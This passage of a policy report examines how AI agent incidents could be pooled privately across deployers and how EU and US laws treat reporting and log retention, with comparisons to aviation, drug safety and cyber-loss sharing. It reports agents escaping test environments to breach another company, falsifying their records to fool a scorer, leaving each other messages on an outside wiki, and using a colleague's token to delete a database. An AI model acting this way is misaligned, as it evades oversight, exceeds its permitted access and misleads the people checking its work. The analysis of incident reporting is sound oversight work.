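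The system has to divide its privacy budget, the total ε it is allowed, among all the details it records. If it tracked the model, task, tool and outcome at two levels of detail each, it would split the budget for finding categories eight ways, and the noise in each part would be almost three times as large. Rare categories would be lost first. Chen and colleagues also found that long sequences of changing topics remain difficult, which is a serious weakness for agent logs because the order of events often matters. An agent that finds a token while tidying files is less alarming than one that searches for a token after a permission error.

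*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts, similarly recommends that report categories be detailed enough to separate important cases but broad enough that each contains a reasonable number of reports. Public incident reports could supply new names for the shared list, and private counts could then show how common each failure is. After the false police tip became public, for example, a pool's operators could have added "submitted false information to a real website" and asked deployers to search their old logs for it.

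### Repeated questions and false answers

Each new question about the same companies weakens their privacy protection. If the pool's operators published a count each month with ε = 1, the combined ε after a year could be 12. An outcome could then be more than 160,000 times as likely with a company's data as without it, which is very little protection. If the twelve counts instead shared a yearly ε of 1, with a cap of five each month, the noise on each would be about 85, when the average is only three or four deletions. The operators therefore have to decide in advance which questions are worth asking. Google's key service can enforce that decision by limiting how many times a program may use each upload.

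False reports are harder to prevent. Prio's checks would reject a report of a million deletions but accept a report of five from a company that had none. Eight such companies could raise a true total of 40 deletions to 80. A company could also falsely report zero every year, and the collector couldn't tell it from a careful one.

Pustozerova and colleagues describe a more deliberate attack, in which someone submits false reports and combines them with the published totals to uncover a competitor's incident. Differential privacy limits what the attacker can learn if the competitor's whole contribution counts as one record, but it does not correct the total for the false reports. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that a compromised agent may alter its own logs, and an honest deployer would then unknowingly report a false count.

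Auditors could check some of this by inspecting a few deployers at random, provided that every deployer had sent them a fingerprint of its log with each count. These inspections would catch a deployer that had ignored deletions in its own records, but not one that had failed to record the sessions.

### Counts first, logs on request

Because a count cannot explain a failure, the deployers could combine private counts with requests for logs as follows.

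1. Each deployer labels its sessions from a shared list of failures and keeps the complete logs on its own systems for at least a year.
2. It submits its counts and task totals through secure aggregation, with shared noise.
3. If the number of failures and the number of affected companies both rise well above normal, the collector describes the pattern to all the deployers.
4. Deployers with matching cases send a redacted log of one session. Investigators ask for a full log only if the redacted ones do not explain the cause.

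Microsoft's crash reports work similarly, but Microsoft could request more data from the next computer that had the same fault. Here the collector does not know which companies had deletions, so it has to ask all of them and hope that some answer.

The counting stage would work fairly well for the 40 deletions. Suppose the noise is 7 and the collector raises an alarm when the noisy count reaches 60. If nothing has changed, the collector would raise a false alarm in about 2% of years. If deletions have doubled to 80, it would raise the alarm about 96% of the time. Around 66 companies would then have at least one case, and if one in ten replied, investigators would receive six or seven logs. That might be enough to show that the updated model tends to look for other credentials after a permission error.

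However, a year is a long time to wait when a model may change several times in that time. Quarterly counts of deletions would not help much, because a rise from 10 to 20 is easy to overlook with noise of 7. Counts of near misses would be more useful. If there are ten near misses for every deletion, the pool would normally have about 100 a quarter. Four quarterly counts could share a yearly ε of 1, with a cap of five near misses per company each quarter. The noise on each count would be about 28, so a jump from 100 to almost 200 would usually be noticeable.

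Counting affected companies as well as failures makes the alarm harder to abuse. If four companies each reported five fake deletions, they could raise the number of failures from 40 to 60 and cause investigators to request their competitors' logs. But the number of affected companies would rise only from 36 to about 40, which is within normal variation.

Differential privacy protects the counts but not the replies to the request for logs. A company that replies reveals that it had a deletion, and redacting its logs may not hide its identity from the other deployers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data. The deployers could send the logs to an independent investigator, who would share only the cause. But companies with embarrassing logs would still be the least likely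 to reply, so the investigator might learn mostly about well-run companies.

No publicly documented system appears to collect private counts of agent incidents from many deployers, let alone use them to request logs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says there is still no aggregator for the subtler failures that companies discover internally. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent events, all of them already public. The systems at Google and Anthropic analyse the use of each company's own products. But the necessary parts exist. Monitoring software that runs on customer-held data could produce the labels, Prio could add them up, and drug-safety researchers already send queries to hospitals and insurers that keep their own records.

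The incidents of 2026 would have been harder for this design to detect than the deleted databases. Anthropic's three break-ins happened at one organisation, so they would have added only three to a total with noise of 7, which would not have triggered an alarm. The false police tip would have added nothing, because nobody had a label for it. A single break-in can justify an investigation whatever the total is, so deployers would also have to report serious incidents individually.

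## Whether reporting law reaches the deployer's logs

Most deployers have no duty under AI law to report a serious agent incident or to show anyone their logs. AI laws mainly require reports from the developers of the most capable models, and usually only when the harm is severe. Older privacy laws weren't written with agents in mind, but they cover more companies and would require the clinic-software company to tell its customers about the deleted database.

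The table compares the rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rules | Who tells whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Logs and records | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2, 2027) | The system's provider tells the national authority; the deployer tells the provider, then the authority | Serious incidents; deployers also report certain risks before any harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure. Deployers: immediately | Provider and deployer each keep the logs they control for at least six months | No routine publication |
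| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models (in force) | The model provider tells the EU AI Office | Serious incidents; near misses only as background to one | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Incident records for five years under the code | No routine publication |
| California SB 53 (in force) | The developer tells the state's emergency office | Critical safety incidents; no general duty on near misses | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No rule on activity logs | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
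| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | The developer tells the state | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | No duty on deployers | New York: yearly report |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | The developer tells the Commerce Department | Stolen model weights, deception of the developer or loss of control, even without harm | 72 hours | Left to later rules | Register of large developers |
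| White House process (in preparation) | The developer tells federal officials | Incidents involving its models | "Immediately" | Undecided | Undecided |
| Ten federal practices (voluntary) | Organisations that train or test agents, and possibly deployers, tell those affected and the government | Control incidents and near misses | None that binds | Preserved evidence and tamper-resistant logs | Public sharing encouraged |
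| CIRCIA, US cyber reporting law (rule not final) | Operators of critical infrastructure tell CISA | Substantial cyber incidents; no near misses | 72 hours; 24 for ransom payments | Relevant logs for two years, as proposed | Anonymised findings |
| EU data protection law (in force) | The organisation responsible for the data tells the data protection authority; its contractors tell that organisation | Personal data breaches, including accidental loss; no near misses | 72 hours | A record of every breach | People at high risk hear directly |

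### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules on logs apply to "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists these by use, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit or deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it operates. For most uses, the article does not specify which events, so a log could meet the requirement without containing every prompt and reasoning trace. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, but each only has to keep the logs it controls. If all the logs stay on the deployer's systems, only the deployer has to keep them. National authorities can request logs, but neither company has to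 send them anywhere routinely.

Keeping logs for six months would have been enough to preserve the records of the false police tip, which Anthropic found after 72 days. It might not have preserved the records of the January break-in, which took about seven months to come to light.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs in use. Deployers may supply some of this data, but Article 26 requires them only to inform the provider "where relevant", which is far less than handing over their logs.

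A report becomes compulsory after a "serious incident". According to Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, the Act limits these to events that lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
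- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters a lot for agents. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 counts harm as indirect when it results from a person acting on a system's wrong output, as when a doctor relies on a faulty reading of a scan.

Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could hamper a later inquiry into the cause. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If the deployer can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer.

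Article 26 also requires something like near-miss reporting. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority, even if nobody has been harmed. But the duty covers dangers in the system, so a deployer could treat one odd session as a local mistake and not report it.

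None of this binds deployers yet. Hennis notes that an EU regulation adopted in July 2026 postponed the Article 26 duties for Annex III uses to December 2, 2027. Until then, a hospital whose agent sorts emergency patients can delete its logs without breaching the AI Act.

### Developers of the largest models in the EU

Since August 2025, Article 55 has placed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026.

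The general-purpose AI code of practice, which OpenAI and other developers signed in 2025, adds the details in Commitment 9. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. They keep the documentation for at least five years. A report should include any patterns that seem connected to the incident, such as data on near misses, but a near miss alone doesn't require a report.

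The code also asks signatories to tell users and other companies how to report incidents to the signatory, but deployers don't have to use that channel. The deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that stores no content for a customer may never learn of an incident and never have a deadline to meet.

### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

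1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm results from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident;
3. the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

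Only the last kind can occur without harm. Developers report to the California Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept reports from the public. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the office will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta say both laws shorten the deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition.

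The FRONTIER Act would lower the threshold considerably. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four co-sponsors on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Developers would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to model weights, deception of the developer or loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. The bill would probably have covered the breach, because a model that breaks out of its test environment has arguably escaped its developer's control, though "loss of control" could also mean something more drastic.

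The required report would only have to give the date, explain why the incident qualified and state whether the developer was using the model internally. Later regulations could require more, but the bill would give officials no power to demand documents, so they might learn that an agent had escaped without seeing any of its log. The bill would also override the three states' reporting laws for developers but let states keep regulating deployers, so any duty on the clinic-software company would still have to come from a state or another federal law.

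### The federal process of October 2026

In early October the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its report is due in early February 2027.

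After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer writes that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. Developers have strong reasons to cooperate with the White House, but its demand is not a statute. Nearly two months later, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report such breakouts.

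### The ten voluntary practices

The day after Michael's appointment, NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance on control incidents, which has ten practices.

1. Limit each agent to the access its task requires, give it clear boundaries and build a way to stop it quickly.
2. Prepare staff with severity scores, drills and outside auditors, and open a channel through which affected outsiders can report problems.
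3. Monitor for unexpected activity.
4. Test the monitors and protect them from interference.
5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence.
6. Stop the unwanted activity.
7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting.
8. Coordinate with affected parties.
9. Notify the government.
10. Share information publicly.

The fifth practice deals most directly with logs. According to Hoefer's summary of the guidance, an organisation should preserve evidence, reconstruct what its agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs and look for the root cause. It should then write an after-action report and strengthen its controls before the system resumes. An organisation can do all of this on its own servers, so it can follow the guidance while keeping its logs local.

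The last three practices concern sharing information outside the organisation. Hoefer says the guidance creates channels for sharing both incidents and near misses with the three agencies. This covers more than any of the state laws, since a control incident need not affect anyone outside the operator. It also covers more than a cybersecurity duty, because the definition of a control incident can include an unauthorised payment or a message to a stranger.

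The guidance may apply to deployers, but it doesn't specify which practices apply to them or when. In its press release, NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses SI to adopt the practices. But the release describes control incidents as actions with "real-world impacts", a condition missing from the guidance's definition. A hospital that read only the release might conclude that an agent it stopped before any real-world impact had not caused an incident.

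*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance also cautions against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain agents during tests. This advice will be hard for companies to follow. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems for this work because there was too much data for people to read. Small deployers have less data, but also fewer people to read it.

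NIST has acknowledged that more work is needed on who should do what when a deployer's agent fails. In May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. The workshop followed the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for AI to become part of existing incident-response practice in the public and private sectors (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, workshop slides, 2026). NIST's report on the findings, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (Internal Report 8621, November 2026), lists areas for future work, including evidence collection, information sharing and "clarifying coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers, and users".

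### The deleted database under these rules

Suppose two companies sell the same appointment software to clinics, and at each company a coding agent deletes the live database. One company uses a provider's hosted model, and the other runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The next table shows who outside the company would have to be told about the deletion as its consequences get worse.

| What happens | Provider-hosted model | Self-hosted open-weight model |
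|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the token, but the engineer stops it before it acts | Nobody; the company may report a near miss to the federal agencies | The same |
| The agent deletes the database and the company restores it within the hour | The clinics | The clinics |
| The appointments are gone for good | The clinics; in the EU, probably the data protection authority and perhaps the patients | The same |
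| The agent reads patients' names before deleting the table | Possibly the clinics, patients and regulators, if the provider had no right to receive the names | Nobody extra |
| A patient misses urgent treatment and suffers serious harm | The model's provider may owe a report if it finds out | The model's developer may owe one too, but is unlikely to find out |

None of the AI laws in the first four rows would require either company to keep its agent's log. Repairing a database is not a high-risk use under Annex III, so the EU's duties to keep logs and report incidents would not apply even after 2027. The state laws bind developers rather than deployers, and nobody has died or been injured.

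The companies' duty to report comes from privacy law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes accidental destruction or loss. The clinics are responsible for their patients' data and the software company handles it for them, so the company must tell the clinics without undue delay. The clinics then have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to patients is high, the clinics must also tell the patients. If the data is quickly restored from backup, the clinics might only have to record the breach internally.

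In the United States, the HIPAA health privacy rules similarly require a company that handles patient data for clinics to tell those clinics about security incidents, including the unauthorised destruction of data. However, the rules on notifying patients and the government concern improper access or disclosure, so losing the appointments would not by itself trigger them.

Self-hosting clearly changes the result only in the fourth row. If the agent looked at some of the appointments first, the hosted model received patients' names. If the company never signed a HIPAA agreement with the model's provider, perhaps because it expected the agent to work only on test data, sending those names could itself be a reportable breach. With a self-hosted model, the names would have stayed on the company's machines.

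The AI laws become relevant again if a patient is seriously harmed. In the EU, the deletion could count as indirectly leading to serious harm, and the model's provider might have to report it to the AI Office. California's third kind of incident requires a bodily injury and a loss of control. An agent that used a colleague's token to get around a permission error might meet the second requirement, but the statute does not define loss of control. In either case, the model's developer would learn of the injury only if someone told it, because the injury happened at a clinic and would not appear in any agent log. The company using the hosted model could expect its provider to investigate a complaint, but an open-weight model's developer has no record of the session, and the deployer has no duty to send one.

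None of these reports includes the activity log. The clinics would learn that their appointments were gone, but perhaps not that an agent had deleted them. A data protection authority would count the case among thousands of other data losses, and unless it asked specifically about AI, it could not tell whether the same model had done this elsewhere.

A few deployers face stricter rules. EU banks must report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. In the United States, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes a duty on critical infrastructure operators to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA's 2024 proposal would also require them to preserve relevant logs for two years, making it one of the few US rules that would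 apply directly to a deployer's agent logs. But the law concerns incidents that happen "without lawful authority", and lawyers could dispute whether an agent acting for its own company lacks that authority. CISA also missed its September target for finalizing the rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review on November 10.

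### What the Hugging Face breach tested

The Hugging Face breach is hard to fit under California's law. OpenAI's agents stole private code, but nobody was physically injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The closest fit is deception of the developer, since some agents had falsified parts of their own records. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and it would be difficult to show that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' threshold.

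In the EU, OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which euronews described in October as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all.

Fischer and Presta explain that the Act's definition arguably excludes the breach, because it led to none of the four listed outcomes. The Commission's guidelines say that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. Hennis is more willing to treat the breach as covered by the Act, because the agents left a test environment and reached another company's systems. OpenAI also signed a code that sets a reporting deadline specifically for cybersecurity breaches, which makes it awkward for the company to argue that such breaches don't count. But the code is voluntary and doesn't change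 the statute, and a court might read the four outcomes literally.

Another OpenAI case shows the kind of incident that falls below the reporting threshold. On September 5, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had written to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. Reuters reported that company officials had known for weeks. Hennis compares the episode with each part of the EU definition and finds that only harm to property is even arguable, and that a few posts on an abandoned wiki fall well short of serious damage. OpenAI said it should disclose more cases of this kind and acknowledged that AI companies had no agreed way of reporting them.

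Yet the wiki was a useful warning, because agents that find places outside their test environment to leave each other messages can coordinate in ways their operators don't expect, as they did before the Hugging Face breach. A law that requires reports only of serious harm would at best cover the breach, but not the earlier behaviour that made it possible.

Shorter deadlines would not have helped much either, because every deadline starts when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine days after it found the false tip. That would have missed a 72-hour deadline by six days, but the tip had already been in its logs for more than two months. Only OpenAI, which took a month to tell the Australian government, would have missed a 15-day deadline by a wide margin.

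### Where to set the threshold

Companies that already report cyber incidents have a practical objection to wider duties. A single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to AMPYX CYBER's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. The consultancy advises such companies, so it has an interest in the subject, but the overlap is real. If the clinic-software company also had to tell an AI regulator about its deleted database, the same few engineers would have to write reports while trying to restore the appointments.

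Broad definitions also produce more reports to read. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* adds that complicated definitions take up time, because staff have to decide whether an event counts while the attack continues.

The number of reports from developers, however, looks manageable. Johnson reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of test agents may have escaped over the summer of 2026. A thousand escapes in three months would mean about 11 reports a day, which a small office could read. The same rule would be much harder to run for deployers, since they have far more agents and many of their near misses are ordinary permission errors. That difficulty is a good reason to set a lower reporting threshold for developers than for deployers, but it does little to justify exempting developers from reporting most escapes that injure nobody.

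A narrow reporting duty leaves most incidents private, but the reports it requires concern the worst cases, which interest prosecutors and plaintiffs most. A wider duty would also cover many harmless events that a company could describe with little legal risk. California exempts reports from public-records requests, which protects them from journalists, but a court could still order the company to produce the underlying log.

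Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie cyber reporting to the public purposes it serves. For agents, this would mean different deadlines for different purposes. The clinics need to know about their appointments within hours, but a regulator looking for a common cause could wait for monthly or quarterly totals.

The Frontier Model Forum makes a related distinction between formal reports to a government body and the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. A short list of formally reportable events would be easier to accept if companies had to preserve evidence of events not on the list, so that investigators could examine it later.

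No law in force requires ordinary deployers to keep agent logs. The AI Act's six-month retention rule comes closest, but whether it applies depends on the field in which a system is used, regardless of what an agent can do there. It will cover a system that ranks job applicants but not a coding agent with an access token for every clinic's appointments. Lawmakers could extend the rule to agents that can delete data, spend money or contact outsiders, and the logs could stay on the deployer's own systems. The main drawbacks would be the storage, the work of securing it and a longer record that a court could demand.

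## What aviation, medicine and cybersecurity show about sharing

No AI law in force makes ordinary deployers report most agent failures, so outsiders will hear about many of them only if deployers choose to share. Airlines, insurers and large companies have faced similar choices for years, and many shared when the body collecting the data could not punish them, or when they could keep their records and send only totals. Legal protection alone seems to have achieved much less. Aviation's pooled data already contained the warning signs before a fatal collision in 2025, but nobody acted on them.

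### Nine industries compared

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim compare incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identify seven features on which reporting systems differ, such as who reports and who learns the reporter's identity, and classify selected systems by those features. Their table of results omits workplace safety and healthcare because reporting in both is highly decentralised. Their method can show which practices are common but can't determine which features made a system succeed.

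Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try both to help an industry learn and to hold companies accountable, because the two goals call for opposite designs. Legal duties to report usually cover severe harm, and the reports go to a regulator. Near misses mostly come in through voluntary channels, which people trust more when the body running them can't fine anyone. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm, so a duty to report only major harm would have missed nearly all of them.

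Legal duties do produce reports. By one estimate, manufacturers that have to report submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the main database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But companies also use gaps in the rules. Some states didn't require companies to report breaches of encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A rule for agents that exempted test environments would leave a similar gap. For example, the agent that deleted the clinics' appointments was supposed to be working on a test copy.

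Anonymity helps most when the reporter is a person who could lose their job. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts couldn't obtain the reports, though survey answers may not match behavior. Companies that report under a legal duty usually have to identify themselves, at least to the authority. That suits agent incidents, because an investigator who needs the log can't request it from an anonymous company.

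The comparison also suggests that, without direction, most reports would go to the seller. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A clinic that lost its appointments would probably complain to the software company, and the model provider might never hear about it.

### Pilots' reports and protection from penalties

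On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

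The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 to close that gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, pays for it, but NASA runs it and cannot punish pilots. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report.

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker describes what went wrong.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it suggests a hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it.
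3. For reports that need more analysis, an analyst may phone the reporter to ask for details.
4. Staff remove everything that identifies the reporter and send back a slip that proves the report was filed.
5. They add the most useful reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

In return, the FAA will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence, even if it finds that they broke a rule. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the reporter filed within ten days, and they had no FAA violation in the previous five years. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal incompetence. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* also bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes. The same scheme for agent incidents would protect an engineer who stopped the deletion in time, but probably not one who reported it after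 the appointments were gone.

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Many of the fixes are mundane. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. The reports also helped shape the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

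All these reports need expert readers. Linda Connell, the system's director at the time, said in an older InvestigateWest article that about ten part-time experts reviewed them and that funding had been flat since 1997. The number of reports per month has risen from about 400 in the early years to more than 10,000. NASA also has no authority to make anyone fix a hazard.

The database is a poor source of failure rates. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often treat the data as statistically valid when they are not. Pilots who want protection have an extra reason to report, and pilots cannot report mistakes they never noticed.

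The US railways copied the design, with NASA again running the system, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidential reports and a trusted operator were evidently not enough to make the system succeed. Wei and Heim attribute the failure to a lack of industry support, whereas the FAA had involved airlines and pilots early.

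### Flight data and the collision over the Potomac

Since 2007, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has combined pilots' reports with data from flight recorders and radar, so it doesn't have to rely on pilots noticing their mistakes. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, removes identifying details and analyses the data. According to ASIAS, each member owns what it submits, other members cannot access it directly, and nobody may use it to punish anyone. An airline can compare its figures with a norm calculated from all members' data.

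ASIAS now lists 45 commercial airlines and 161 smaller operators as members. In 2020, its 41 member airlines accounted for about 99% of US airline operations. The business aviation association NBAA says that many operators generate too little data to understand their own risks. A MITRE official told Business Aviation Insider that the smallest operators gain the most from sharing. A deployer whose agents run 10,000 tasks a year is in a similar position.

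But collecting the data did not guarantee that anyone would use it. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, by its chair, Homendy (2026), describes what several organisations could have known beforehand.

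Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 reports, about 18 a year, of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport through their airlines' reporting programmes. Radar data for 2018 to 2025 showed that helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of aeroplanes 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. Even if every report described one of these encounters, the reports would cover only about a quarter of them. Using a looser measure, within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, FlightGlobal gives a total of 15,214 encounters between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 390 a month.

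ASIAS had access to these looser proximity data but did not actively monitor them. The FAA's air traffic organisation also had the data, and its software flagged 874 potentially risky events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Its reviewers, who were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near midair collision. After a near collision in 2013, controllers at the airport had proposed moving the helicopter route, but the FAA did not adopt the idea.

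Other organisations had too little information. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, belonged to ASIAS but could not see the proximity data. The Army did not take part and had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners' cockpits, and one changed its procedures when it found out. Deployers could be just as unaware of trouble their agents cause on other companies' systems.

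Homendy reports that the NTSB wants the FAA to define close encounters, publish a database of them and promptly notify everyone involved. Confidentiality was only part of the problem. ASIAS had limited what outsiders could see, and in 2021 even the FAA's own safety inspectors did not receive its national trends, but the FAA had plenty of other data and still missed the risk. A pool of agent incidents would therefore need someone responsible for watching particular counts and a way to warn the companies involved.

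### Questions sent to medical records

The FDA's Sentinel system monitors the safety of medicines without pooling medical records, which insurers and health systems keep on their own computers.

1. Each organisation converts its records to a common format, with the same fields for prescriptions, diagnoses and hospital stays.
2. The FDA asks a question, such as how often people who start taking a medicine have a serious bleed. A coordinating centre turns it into a program.
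3. Each organisation runs the program on its own records, checks the output and returns a summary, usually a set of counts.
4. The centre combines the summaries.

Sentinel can supply the number of people taking a drug, which voluntary reports lack. The FDA received many reports of serious bleeding after it approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010. Nobody could tell from these reports whether the drug was more dangerous than warfarin, the older alternative, because doctors tend to report more problems with new drugs. Sentinel's pilot programme compared new users of the two drugs and found no higher rate of bleeding with dabigatran.

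That quick comparison, however, made little adjustment for differences between the patients. A later FDA study of older patients on Medicare did adjust for them, and found more major gastrointestinal bleeding with dabigatran but fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain. The reports had exaggerated the danger, as the pilot had indicated, but the pilot had missed a real difference. Differences between tasks can distort comparisons of agents in the same way.

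Sentinel has cost the FDA well over $100 million, and its partners need staff to convert and check their data. The system works best when a diagnosis code or prescription record captures the harm. Insurance claims usually omit medicines that patients buy without a prescription, and diagnosis codes can be wrong. For many questions, the FDA has judged Sentinel insufficient, and it can then order the manufacturer to do a study.

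Of these systems, Sentinel is the best model for deployers that want to keep their logs local. They could all run the same query to count how often an agent used a different credential after a permission error. They would first have to agree on how to record permission errors and credentials, and do so again when their tools changed.

### Cyber losses that nobody else could read

Companies often refused to reveal their losses from cyberattacks even to a trusted third party, because it could be hacked or leak the data by accident. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* describes how MIT researchers tried to solve this with SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement). Companies submit encrypted figures, the system adds them up without decrypting them, and every participant has to help decrypt the result.

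Six companies took part in the first run in 2020. They learned which security failures had cost the group the most, which none of them could have worked out alone. Three kinds of failure, including failures to prevent malware attacks, had each cost the group more than $1 million, according to MIT News.

The prototype described in *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) was cumbersome. Staff had to enter the data by hand at computers with no network connection, and the system could only count and add. One company also submitted its data in the wrong format.

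*Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, describes a later run with 25 companies from one industry, whose combined revenue was over $23 billion. Each company rated 22 of its security measures and reported how many incidents had cost it more than $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023, its total losses, and which measures had failed. Each could then privately compare its defences with the group's average and estimate its own risk.

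SCRAM divides the loss from an incident equally among the measures that failed, up to five of them. If a company blamed a $100,000 deletion on a token with too many permissions and a missing confirmation step, each would be assigned $50,000 of the loss, even if the token had mattered far more. Reynolds and colleagues also accept some imprecision to protect privacy. They cannot inspect and clean individual entries, so they might never notice if a company typed an extra zero.

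The 25 companies all belonged to an information-sharing organisation, so they had already shown some willingness to cooperate. SCRAM is good evidence that companies will contribute sensitive figures if nobody else can read them, but weaker evidence that companies with no history of sharing would join.

### What legal protection did for cyber-threat sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 tested whether US companies would share more threat information, such as the address of an attacking server, if Congress reduced their legal risk. It protected companies from lawsuits over sharing this information if they followed the Act's rules. It also exempted the information from public-records requests and limited how regulators could use it. The Department of Homeland Security ran a free automated exchange for sharing it.

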